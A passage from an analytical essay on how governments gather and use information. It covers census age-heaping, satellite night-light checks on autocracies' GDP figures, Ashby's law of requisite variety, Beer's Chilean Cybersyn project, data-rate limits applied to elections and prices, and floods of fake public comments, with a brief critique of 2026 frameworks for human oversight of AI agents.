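Political scientists have since tried to measure how well states know their populations. In *The Art of Counting the Governed*, Lee and Zhang (2013) used the accuracy of censuses as a measure, and they later produced yearly figures for a global sample from 1960. They look for *age-heaping*, which occurs because people who do not know their exact age tend to give one that ends in 0 or 5. If everyone knew their age, about a fifth of adults would have such an age, so if a census records 30 per cent, at least one adult in ten has the wrong age on the form. A state that registers births and issues papers should have less heaping, because people then know their ages and officials can check them.

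Heaping has other causes too. In *Age is measured with systematic measurement error in developing country surveys*, Rosenzweig found that clustering was too extreme to be random error and was related to traits that plausibly affect whether respondents can or want to give accurate information. Economic historians usually read heaping as a sign of poor numeracy rather than of a weak state. In *Cognition, Culture, and State Capacity*, A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari measured heaping in nineteenth-century Italy by province, education, gender and marital status. They concluded that it reflects people's education and skills, but also culture and state capacity. A high figure therefore shows that a state's age data are poor, but not why.

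Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, measured the state's instruments instead of their accuracy. For 85 states from 1789 onwards, they recorded whether each one

- held a reliable census regularly
- kept civil registers
- kept population registers
- had a permanent statistical agency
- published statistical yearbooks regularly.

They combined the five institutions using *item response theory*, a method for marking tests. It treats each institution as an exam question, some harder than others, and estimates one underlying ability from the pattern of passes. They avoided measures based on results, such as vaccination rates, because it would be circular to infer capacity from good policy and then use that capacity to explain good policy.

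States that gave the vote to more people tended to have higher information capacity, but increases in political competition showed no such link. This fits the view that people gain from being counted, though a larger electorate also needs longer voter lists, whatever the voters want. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer) finds, from cross-country statistics and the histories of Argentina and Chile, that information capacity contributes to the capacity to tax. That result fits Scott's account as well as it fits the view that people gain from being counted.

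Both measures miss what happens after the data are collected. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (Tang, 2024) distinguishes the state's collection of census data from its later modification of them. A country can have excellent enumerators, a statistical agency and a yearbook, and still publish false figures.

### When those measured control the gauge

False figures are a particular danger when officials' careers depend on them. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Even a simplified figure, if true, would have shown how little grain there was to take.

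Suppose the state consists of true growth and the amount of exaggeration, both steady over time, and the only output is reported growth, their sum. C and CA are then both (1, 1), so the matrix that stacks them has rank 1. More reports of the same kind don't help, because a report of 5 per cent could mean 5 per cent growth and no exaggeration, or 3 per cent growth and 2 points of exaggeration, however many years the reports continue. A second gauge that responds only to true growth adds the row (1, 0) and raises the rank to 2.

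Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used the light that satellites record at night as this second gauge. Night-time light rises with economic activity, and governments can't easily fake it. He compared changes in light with official growth figures for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, grouping the countries by their Freedom in the World index scores. The same growth in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so that, in the Becker Friedman Institute's example, true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. Over 21 years at those rates, the economy would grow by 52 per cent, but official figures would show 75 per cent.

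The gap remained after Martinez accounted for many differences between countries that might lead autocracies to grow in ways that produce less light, including the structure of their economies and how developed they were. It was also larger when governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* with him, the apparent excess in the national accounts is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which no outsider can check. It does not appear in international trade, where other countries keep records of the same shipments.

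The lights are also a rough gauge. In *Illuminating the Global South*, Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) corrected a series from 1992 to 2023 for sensors reaching their maximum reading over bright cities, glow spreading into neighbouring areas, and changes in the satellites over the years. The corrected series predicted local development in low-income settings better than the raw one. These faults would explain Martinez's result only if they differed systematically between autocracies and democracies. The 35 per cent figure describes autocracies as a group, so it can't be used to correct any one country's accounts.

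Rulers are misled when provincial officials inflate figures before reporting them. If a ruler instead orders the statistical office to inflate the figures, he can still ask for the originals. Farrell and Shalizi report that China's leaders have rewarded or sidelined provincial officials according to measures such as GDP growth, that officials learned to manipulate the numbers, and that their superiors then looked for more reliable ones. Punishing honest statisticians also misleads rulers, because the statisticians' successors learn what to report. The Soviet state executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census after it produced unwelcome results.

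### Reading records by machine

Most of a state's information sits in documents that nobody has time to read together. Farrell and Shalizi imagine files in a Nebraska field office that would be valuable if combined with statistics collected in Florida and national data held near Washington. Language models can do much to connect such sources once they are machine-readable. They can also summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed rule, or translate between the jargons of different armed services. In the test's terms, the models add rows to C, and some of those rows may cover quantities that no statistic covered before.

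The model that supplies these readings also simplifies. In 2023 Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade applied Scott's argument to technology companies, which sort people by machine-learned categories instead of census categories. In *AI as Governance* (2025), Farrell described markets, bureaucracy and democracy as systems that make human relations tractable "albeit with some loss of information". The 2026 essay with Shalizi calls any such summary a *coarse-graining*, meaning a simplified representation intended to keep the important features. It argues that training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse results in rare cases in exchange for better ones in common cases. The model's output may not show that a case is rare.

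Suppose 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 12 of them report a fault in a bridge that nobody else has noticed. A summary of the themes raised by at least 1 per cent of commenters would omit the fault, although it may be the most useful thing in the comments. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argued in 2024 that language models are good at grouping common patterns in public comments and poor at spotting what is new. He argued from how the models work, without measured error rates, and the models have improved since then. An official can also ask for unusual comments or read the originals, whereas the Prussian foresters cleared away what their tables had left out. But the official first has to suspect that something is missing.

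Using algorithms to decide individual cases raises a related problem. In a comparison by the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, which Farrell and Shalizi quote, an official who meets an odd case uses it to refine her understanding of the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, possibly with great confidence. The official's revised understanding is a kind of observation, and a government that replaces her with the algorithm loses it.

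Farrell and Shalizi also stress that nobody can say exactly what a language model leaves out. Anyone could see that a forester's table had no column for mushrooms. But a language model's internal categories may not match any human concept, so the people they disadvantage may struggle to explain what has gone wrong, as the wheat farmers did.

People can still influence how they are measured when a language model writes the reports. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if China's senior officials judged their juniors by such reports, the juniors would arrange for the model to read flattering documents. They do not firmly predict which side would gain, because that depends on the technology and how each side uses it. An outside measure such as night lights would still help, because the juniors do not report it.

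Farrell and Shalizi, drawing on Yang (2026), describe a further limit on police states. A model that predicts unrest has to learn from past unrest, but repression stops people from showing their discontent openly, so the state has few examples of the behaviour it most wants to predict.

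## Compare the range of responses with the range of disturbances

A government can know the state of its country exactly and still have too few ways to respond to it. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the minimum variation in outcomes that a controller can achieve with a given number of responses.

### Ashby's table game

Ashby presented the law as a game between two players, D for the disturbance and R for the regulator, or steerer. D picks a row of a table. R sees the row, then picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

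| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get the outcome *a* by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It could also force *b* or *c*. If R had only the response α, D would decide the outcome.

No column of the table contains the same letter twice, so two disturbances that meet the same response always end differently. To get the same outcome from two rows, R has to change columns. With three columns it can do this for at most three rows, and a fourth row brings in a new outcome. In general,

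number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

or, with all three varieties in bits,

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Suppose a district may be short of 0 to 63 lorryloads of grain, and a relief office has four possible responses. Under the law of requisite variety, at least 64/4 = 16 outcomes remain, or 6 − 2 = 4 bits. If the office can send 0, 16, 32 or 48 loads, it can reduce every shortage to between 0 and 15 loads, which leaves 16 outcomes. If it can send only 0, 1, 2 or 3 loads, it can still reduce the outcomes to 16, with shortages of 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 60, but people may starve. The law limits the number of outcomes, not their severity. An office that has to remove every shortage exactly needs 64 responses, but four are enough if a shortage of up to 15 loads is tolerable.

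The law sets a minimum number of outcomes, which R may not be able to reach with a particular table. Ashby's larger example has nine disturbances and three responses, so the minimum is three outcomes, but the best R can achieve with that table is five. The gap is much larger for a central bank that sets one interest rate for ten regions. With 1,024 patterns of boom and slump and seven possible rate moves, the minimum is 147 outcomes. But if the rate shifts every region by the same amount, the bank can bring only two patterns to the same outcome, all regions booming and all regions slumping, which leaves 1,023 outcomes. Ten regional taxes with two settings each would give 1,024 responses, and a government could then bring all ten regions to the same level.

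### The entropy form

Counting gives every disturbance equal weight, however rare. *Entropy* accounts for rarity by measuring the average number of bits needed to identify which disturbance has occurred. If half of all months bring no shortage and the other 63 shortages share the rest equally, the entropy is about 4 bits instead of 6.

Ashby proved the law again in this form. Write H(D), H(R) and H(E) for the entropies of disturbance, response and outcome, and H_D(R) for the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. The total uncertainty about disturbance and response together is the same whichever comes first, so

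H(D) + H_D(R) = H(R) + H_R(D)

Since no column repeats an outcome, someone who knows the response is at least as unsure of the outcome as of the disturbance, so H_R(D) ≤ H_R(E). And H(R) + H_R(E), the uncertainty about response and outcome together, cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). Putting these together gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R)

If the steerer always answers the same disturbance in the same way, H_D(R) is zero and the formula matches the earlier one. If the relief office picks among its four responses at random, H(R) and H_D(R) are both 2 bits and cancel out, so the office removes none of the variety in the shortages. The steerer can therefore remove at most as many bits of variety as its responses carry about the disturbance.

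Ashby pointed out that his law of requisite variety is related to the tenth theorem in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Under that theorem, a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information it can carry. In Ashby's version, the noise is the disturbance, the correction channel is the steerer, and the message is a constant, such as a room temperature of 20 °C.

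### When the law applies

The proofs assume that the steerer knows the disturbance before it acts. A relief office that sends grain according to last month's shortage removes no variety if each month's shortage is unrelated to the next. A thermostat can react to an open window only once the room has started to cool, so some of the disturbance always gets through. However, a steerer that can act several times before the harm sets in can draw on sequences of responses as well as single ones. Four possible responses in each of three rounds make 64 sequences, though this helps only if the sequences have different effects.

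The proofs also assume that different disturbances would have different outcomes if the steerer did nothing. Often something absorbs the disturbances, so several have the same outcome. Ashby compared a tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of blow nearly harmless, with a fencer without armour, who has to parry each thrust. If a village granary makes each group of four shortages have the same effect, the relief office's 16 outcomes fall to 4. Engineers call this *buffering*, and it subtracts a further term K, here 2 bits, from the minimum variety of outcomes.

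Many people leave out this term and say that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* says that this version does not hold in general. Its example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poison with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. It survives because random movement is usually enough to find somewhere better. Reserves, insurance and flood walls likewise reduce the number of different responses a society needs, so a government can often improve its position by adding a buffer instead of another policy.

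### Whether a good regulator needs a model

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They defined a good regulator as one that keeps the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. They showed that the simplest such regulator responds to each state of the system in one fixed way, and they called it a model because it maps states to responses.

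The proof supports much less than the title suggests. The relief office's rule, which sends 16 loads for any shortage from 16 to 31, counts as a model in this sense, although it can't forecast a harvest. The theorem also measures success by low entropy, so an office that left the district exactly ten loads short every month would score perfectly. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complicated. A regulator that chooses at random between two equally good responses does just as well but isn't covered. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), the theorem also relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

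Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem by redefining "model". Under their definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can treat its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that change sensibly as new readings arrive. Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and the room warms by one degree an hour when the heater is on and cools by one degree an hour when it is off. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. If the heater is on and the next reading is 21 °C, the thermostat switches to "off", and the belief that goes with "off" is true. They proved that an observer can find such beliefs for anything that keeps a system within bounds, and that anything with such beliefs will keep the system within bounds if the beliefs match the real surroundings.

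Because this result is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one state, so its single "belief", that the door is somewhere it can hold it, never changes. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice. Their proof covers only systems without chance events. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) proposes another way to repair Conant and Ashby's result, treating the world and the regulator as computer programs that exchange data.

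The repaired theorem means that a government's success in steering the economy doesn't prove that anyone understands it. For example, a law that raises pensions in line with prices protects pensioners from inflation using only a price index.

### Beer's reducers and amplifiers

Ashby noted in 1958 that a team may be able to handle many times as much variety as one person, but only if someone organises it well. The British management consultant Stafford Beer built a theory of organisation on this idea. A head office always has less variety than the factories or hospitals under it, and these have less than the world they deal with. In Beer's theory, managers therefore need *attenuators*, which reduce the variety that reaches them, and *amplifiers*, which increase the variety of their responses. Averages, standard forms and reports of exceptions are attenuators. Delegation is an amplifier, since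 a hundred local offices with four responses each can respond to a hundred different problems at once, which a head office with four responses can't do.

Every attenuator discards some information. One of Beer's examples is a hospital that records the average temperature of its patients, which hides a patient with a fever who needs isolating. His remedy was to let some signals through regardless of the averages. He called them *algedonic*, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. These alarms go first to the people closest to the problem, then up a level if those people haven't solved it within a set time.

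Beer's *viable system model*, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), divides the work of any organisation that can survive on its own into five functions. In a health service they would look like this:

- System 1 does the work, as hospitals and clinics do.
- System 2 stops the units from getting in one another's way, for example with a shared timetable for ambulances.
- System 3 divides money and staff between the units and checks how they use them.
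- System 4 watches the outside world and the future, such as an ageing population or a new disease.
- System 5 decides what the service is for, and settles disputes between present needs and future ones.

Each hospital, and each ward within it, contains the same five functions on a smaller scale, so most disturbances should never reach the ministry. The model is a useful checklist for spotting when a function is missing, for example when a service has nobody in System 4, but it doesn't measure how much variety each function can handle.

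### Project Cybersyn

Beer got the chance to apply his ideas to a national economy in July 1971, when Fernando Flores, an official at Chile's state development agency, wrote to ask for his help in managing the many companies that President Salvador Allende's government had taken over. Beer arrived in November, and the project they began became known as Cybersyn. The historian Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) is the standard account.

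Telex machines, which send typed messages over a network of lines, linked the factories to Santiago, where the team had time on only one mainframe computer. Engineers drew a flow chart of each plant and chose a few figures for it to report every day, such as output, raw material stocks, energy use and absences.

Beer's method turned such figures into ratios. If a plant makes 60 tonnes a day, could make 80 with its present equipment, and could make 100 with its bottlenecks removed, its productivity is 60/80 = 0.75, its *latency* is 80/100 = 0.8, and its overall performance is 0.6. These ratios let officials compare a cement works with a textile mill. A statistical program called Cyberstride then classified each change in a figure as chance, a sudden jump or the start of a trend, and only the last two called for attention. The plant would get the first warning, and if it didn't correct the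 problem in time, the warning would go up a level.

The project's two other parts were a simulation of the Chilean economy, for trying out policies, and an operations room with seven swivel chairs. People in the chairs could press buttons in the armrests to display charts on the walls, which designers prepared by hand. The team finished a prototype of the room around the end of 1972, but the government never ran the economy from it.

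Cybersyn's main test came in October 1972, when lorry owners went on strike, shopkeepers and professionals joined them, and food and fuel ran short. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where goods were scarce and which lorries were still running, and then to redirect those lorries. In Ashby's terms, the network let the government respond separately to a larger number of different shortages. Cybersyn's statistical program, simulation and operations room contributed little to this.

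The network's effect is hard to separate from that of the government's other measures because no comparable strike took place without it. The government also requisitioned vehicles and relied on volunteers, and the strike ended in early November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

Medina treats the project as a serious attempt to build political values into technology, and shows how hard those values were to keep. Beer wanted factories to keep as much freedom as possible and workers to help design the models of their own plants. In practice the engineers dealt mainly with managers. When the British press reported on the project in early 1973, critics described a country run by computer. The design left most decisions to the factories, but a government that wanted to make every decision centrally could have used the same telex lines.

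Medina also reports that by May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised companies, with about half of the sector's revenue, belonged to the system to some extent. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before it had run long enough, or widely enough, to show whether it could improve production. Its figures also did not cover Chile's worst troubles, which were rapid inflation, a shortage of foreign credit and organised opposition. A daily report on a textile mill's output gives no way to respond to any of them.

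### Whether the law says anything

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to design a controller. Ashby would have accepted the first point. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns what one can arrange in a table, and that its simple cases are trite, such as a photographer with twenty kinds of subject needing twenty camera settings. He thought the law was useful for systems too large for intuition. For example, people commonly said that Hitler had total control over Germany, but according to the law his control amounted to that of one man.

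That example shows that a count of bits may be a poor guide to a decision's effects. An order to invade a country is a choice between very few options, but it can kill millions. Like any one person, Hitler had too little variety to regulate the details of German life himself, but this did not limit the harm he could do.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can count a society's variety without first deciding which differences matter. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, imagines a nation where each citizen is either rich or poor and either communist or capitalist, which gives four possible states per citizen. If the government cares about each person's state, a million citizens have 4^1,000,000 possible states, or 2 million bits of variety. If it cares only how many people are in each of the four groups, the variety is about 57 bits. If it cares only how many rich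 communists there are, the variety is about 20 bits.

People can also use the law to explain anything after the event. If a policy fails, they can say the government had too little variety, and if a policy with few responses succeeds, they can say something buffered the disturbances. To avoid this, an analyst has to list the disturbances, the responses and the acceptable outcomes before looking at the results. The analyst can then use the law to compare two designs, such as one interest rate and ten regional taxes, against the same list. Even a controller with enough responses can fail, as Berrisford points out, because it also needs a tight enough connection to what it controls, and other controllers may be moving the same quantities. Beer's Chilean factories had this problem.

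### Human oversight of AI agents

Several papers from 2026 apply the law to AI. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* presents it as a theorem for a science of AI agents. In its version, the variety left in the outcomes is at least the environment's variety minus the regulator's. This version has no term for buffering, so the objection to the popular version applies to it too. Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their four requirements for control and broaden it to include how often a steerer can intervene and whether it has time to react.

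Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, make the boldest claim. The possible behaviour of a company's agents multiplies with each new agent and tool, while a person's capacity stays the same, so they conclude that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially". They propose the condition

variety of the humans × gain ≥ variety of the agents

where the gain comes from amplifiers and attenuators such as automatic sorting of cases, summaries, and rules that send only the exceptions to a person. They want the condition to hold at the busiest moment, and companies to halt deployment when it fails. They also point out that a company that gets better at launching agents will outgrow its oversight unless it raises the gain at the same pace.

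The advice is sensible, but the condition is less exact than it looks. Suppose 50 agents each choose among 20 tools, and a supervisor has eight possible responses. The agents have 20^50 joint choices, or about 216 bits, and the supervisor has 3 bits. If "variety" means the number of bits, the supervisor needs a gain of 72. If it means the number of states, the gain has to be about 10^64, which no sorting system could have. Telukunta and colleagues also require the oversight system's entropy to be at least as large as the information it carries about the agents. This is true of any two variables, so even a supervisor who approves every request without reading it meets this condition, because both sides are zero.

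Ashby's law also doesn't imply that unaided oversight must fail. The supervisor doesn't have to tell all 20^50 combinations apart if one response, such as switching off all the agents, leads to an acceptable outcome for every dangerous combination. Such a switch needs only one bit. It works if stopping the agents is tolerable, which it may not be once a hospital depends on them, and if the supervisor recognises the danger before the damage is irreversible.

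## Estimate how much information votes, prices and reports carry

Ashby's law gives the number of bits that a steerer's responses must carry, but not how quickly those bits must arrive. Speed matters when a problem grows while the steerer waits. The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum rate of information needed to keep a growing deviation within bounds.

### The data-rate theorem

Suppose a deviation doubles every year unless someone corrects it, and the steerer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With one bit of information a year, the steerer can learn whether it is positive or negative. Subtracting a half if it is positive, or adding a half if it is negative, leaves a deviation between −0.5 and 0.5. A year later it has doubled and lies between −1 and 1 again. If the deviation tripled every year instead, the range would widen to ±1.5 after one year and ±2.25 after two, and one bit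 a year would never be enough to contain it.

In general, growth multiplies the range by a factor *a* in each period, and a message of R bits divides it by 2ᴿ. The range stays bounded only if

R > log₂ *a*

The right-hand side is the number of times the deviation doubles in a period. R has to be strictly larger because new disturbances keep arriving. If they shift the deviation by up to *d* in either direction each period, its range settles at ±*d* / (1 − *a*/2ᴿ). For a deviation that grows by half each year, the range is ±4*d* with one bit a year and ±1.6*d* with two, so a steerer who gets more than the minimum information can keep closer to the target.

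When several deviations grow at once, their doublings add up. The engineers Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, proved general versions of the theorem in the early 2000s. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give Nair and Evans's condition as

R > log₂|η₁| + log₂|η₂| + …

where each η is the factor by which one of the system's natural patterns multiplies itself in a period. The sum leaves out patterns that fade by themselves. According to Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, Tatikonda and Mitter assumed that disturbances have a maximum size, while Nair and Evans allowed disturbances of any size.

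Controlling the debt that grows by a tenth each quarter takes more than 0.14 bits a quarter, or 0.55 a year. If a property boom also grows by a fifth each quarter, controlling both takes 1.6 bits a year. In the two-variable economy, the output gap fades and inflation neither fades nor grows, so any rate above zero is enough, although a very low rate would let inflation drift far from its target.

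The theorem is about linear systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that the same sum, calculated from the slopes at the operating point, gives the smallest rate that will hold a nonlinear system there. Bringing the system back from far away is a different problem, so the theorem applies better to a country drifting off course than to one already in crisis.

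### Bits in a vote

If a country votes every four years and eight parties are equally likely to win, the result carries 3 bits, or 0.75 a year. Voters with no other way to correct their government could restrain deviations whose growth rates total less than 0.75 doublings a year, which is one doubling every 16 months. The debt alone is within this limit, but the debt and the property boom together exceed it. An epidemic that doubles every week would need more than 52 bits a year. Even the debt would drift far between elections, because the range of possible error widens by a factor of 4.6 over sixteen quarters before the election's three bits can cut it to an eighth of its size.

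Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, uses the same figure of three bits every four years. Tang compares democracy to an internet connection with a fast download and almost no upload, because the few bits that voters send lead to decisions that quickly affect everyone. In Tang's view, responding to pandemics and AI-generated scams requires information from the public every day or even every hour.

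The three bits are only a starting point, as these computed cases show.

| What the voters decide | Bits per election | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| Which of eight equally likely parties wins | 3 | 0.75 |
| Which party wins, when two have a 45% chance each and six share the remaining 10% | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| Whether an incumbent with a 95% chance beats one challenger | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| How eight parties divide 100 seats | at most 34.6 | at most 8.7 |
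| Five evenly balanced referendums on the same day | 5 | 1.25 |

An election whose result is certain carries no information, however many people vote. The figure for seats is a maximum because it treats every division of the seats as equally likely, including one in which a single party wins all 100.

Political scientists already have a similar measure. The *effective number of parties* is 1 divided by the sum of the parties' squared shares. *Politics, Bit by Bit* (2025), a preprint, shows that its logarithm is a *Rényi entropy*, a variant of entropy that here gives small parties less weight than ordinary entropy does. If two parties have 45 per cent each and six others share the rest equally, the effective number is 2.5, or 1.3 bits.

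A ballot can also carry more than a cross beside one name. Eight candidates can be ranked in 40,320 orders, so a full ranking carries up to 15.3 bits. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) counts the bits that voters have to send, because a machine does the computing but voters bear the burden of communicating. Under instant-runoff voting, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and those votes pass to each voter's next choice, until someone wins. An electronic system could ask everyone for a favourite, then after each round ask only the voters whose candidate had just dropped out for their next choice. The last-placed candidate never has more than an equal share of the votes, so this takes at most 6.7 bits per voter on average. However many bits voters send, the choice of one winner from eight carries at most 3 bits.

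Polls, protests and court rulings add to the total. If a government's approval could be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent and a poll is accurate to 3 points either way, the poll distinguishes five bands, or 2.3 bits. Fifty polls a year would carry at most 116 bits, and in practice far fewer because approval rarely moves much in a week. A protest can happen at any time, and if every day of the year is equally likely, its date alone carries 8.5 bits. A court ruling may carry only one bit, uphold or strike down, but it applies to one named law, which a general election can't single out.

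Votes also set goals, whereas the theorem takes the target as given and counts only information about how far the system has strayed from it. Voters use the same three bits to choose what they want and to judge how well the government has done it. Someone who picks a party for its pension policy gives the government no information about hospitals. Fewer than three bits are therefore available for correcting mistakes, and nobody can tell from the result how voters split the three between the two uses.

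### Prices as messages

Prices reach people far more often than elections do. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that running an economy would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the relevant facts, but in reality each person has only a few of them. In his example, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or someone finds a valuable new use for the metal, and users economise without knowing which has happened. A price between one cent and 100 dollars has 10,000 possible values, so sending it takes 13.3 bits, whereas a planner would need reports from every mine and factory. A tinsmith doesn't need to know why the price rose, but a government deciding whether to reopen a mine does, and the price doesn't show it.

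Economists later turned the argument into theorems about the *message space*, the set of messages that people in an economy can exchange. Leonid Hurwicz, and then Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in 1974, asked how many numbers a message must contain for people to confirm that an allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. In a market, each person checks whether the proposed trade is the best one available at the proposed prices, and if everyone agrees, the allocation is efficient. With N people and L goods, this takes N × (L − 1) numbers. For 1,000 people and 100 goods, the total is 99,000, made up of 99 prices, since the hundredth good serves as money, and 99 trades for each of 999 people. The trades in money follow from the prices, and the last person's trades follow from everyone else's. If everyone reported their preferences instead, the reports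 would contain more than 5 million numbers, even if each person's preferences fit a quadratic formula, which has 5,150 coefficients for 100 goods.

No other procedure needs fewer numbers than the market if goods are divisible and people prefer mixtures to extremes. The comparison covers only *continuous* procedures, because others could pack two numbers into one. For example, 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324 if their digits alternate. The result is about how much information it takes to confirm the right prices, not how long a market needs to find them.

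Segal (2006) notes that the economy in these theorems differs from many markets that economists now design, where goods are indivisible and communication may be better measured in bits. In such markets, there may be no item prices that lead to the efficient allocation. Suppose Ann values a pair of airport landing slots at 10 and a single slot at nothing, while Ben values one slot, or both, at 6. Ann should get the pair. But each slot must cost at least 6 to deter Ben from buying one, so the pair costs at least 12, more than Ann would pay. Giving Ann the pair therefore requires a separate price for it, such as 8, with each single slot at 6.

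Nisan and Segal proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that this problem is general. Any way of finding the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it, and dividing L indivisible items between two people takes a price for each of the 2ᴸ − 1 possible bundles. That is 1,023 prices for ten items and more than a billion for thirty. Finding the exact best allocation still takes exponential communication even when each extra item is worth less the more one already has. If the items are identical, people can get as close to the best allocation as they like with exponentially less communication. If the items differ but no bundle is worth more than its parts are worth separately, short exchanges of messages can secure at least half of the greatest possible value. Hayek's argument is therefore strongest for identical goods such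 as tin and wheat, and weaker for landing slots or radio licences.

Prices also leave out effects on people who neither buy nor sell. The price of tin does not include the damage to the lungs of people who live downwind of the smelter, unless a tax or a court adds it. People bid with money, so bids understate how much those with little money want something.

### The attention of officials

A government gets most of its information from reports, and its leaders' capacity to take it in usually limits how much it can use. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that a government can handle many issues at once in specialised offices, but its leaders can attend to only a few at a time. An issue stays with the specialists, who change policy little, until it becomes urgent enough to reach the leaders, and then policy may change abruptly.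 Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in the United States federal budget, where most annual changes are very small and a few are very large.

Suppose a country has 100 problems, each equally likely to be getting worse or not. A report on whether each one is getting worse takes 100 bits. A cabinet with time for three problems a month can learn something from the choice of those three, but there are only 161,700 ways to choose three from 100, so the agenda carries at most 17.3 bits. More statistics would not help this cabinet, but it could delegate more of the problems or improve the way its staff choose the three.

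### Flooded comment channels

American federal agencies have to publish most proposed rules and invite public comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 sets of rulemaking documents, or *dockets*. The annual average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025, but the number of dockets did not rise to match. A small number of dockets attract very large organised responses, and this is happening more often. Marcum and Paine, who both read and answered such comments in earlier federal jobs, warn that the total can hide the few comments that would help improve a rule. The law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

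The best-known flood came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal *net neutrality*, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. More than 22 million comments arrived. The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million, and a 19-year-old student for another 7.7 million, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

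Random noise, the kind engineers have in mind, would have done little harm here. Suppose the 4 million genuine comments had split 60 to 40, a margin of 800,000. If each of the 18 million fakes had taken a side at random, they would typically have shifted the margin by about 4,000. But 8.5 million fakes on one side are more than ten times the genuine margin. A channel that can average out random errors may have no defence against deliberate ones.

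Fake comments matter less if the agency is looking for arguments, because a million copies of one letter contain only one argument. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, accepts that there is nothing good about fake comments but says the alarm is overwrought and rests on a misunderstanding of what this kind of rulemaking is for. At a minute each, 22 million comments would occupy one person for about 200 working years, but software can group identical letters in much less time, so a flood of copies is mainly a nuisance.

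Language models remove that protection, because they can word every letter differently. In the clearest recent case, in June 2025, the air-quality authority for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 emails opposing proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. They were sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy tools. Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that a typical agenda item draws no more than a handful of comments. Wilkins' *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* reports that the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. It has not been established that AI wrote the letters, and CiviClick's chief executive says it did not. When the authority asked a small sample of the senders whether they had written, only five replied, and three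 of them knew nothing about it.

Three people out of five is too small a sample to estimate how many of the 20,000 were forged, but any forgery is a reason to check more. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes similar complaints elsewhere. Ten San Francisco Bay Area residents denied sending emails in their names about clean-air rules, and some North Carolina constituents knew nothing of messages supporting a gas pipeline.

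Someone can inflate a public comment count without writing the extra comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that the federal comment form let anyone who attached a file say how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the public count. When they tried this on one docket, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a 2026 proposal about federal grants when the true figure was a little over 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

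### Capacity and influence

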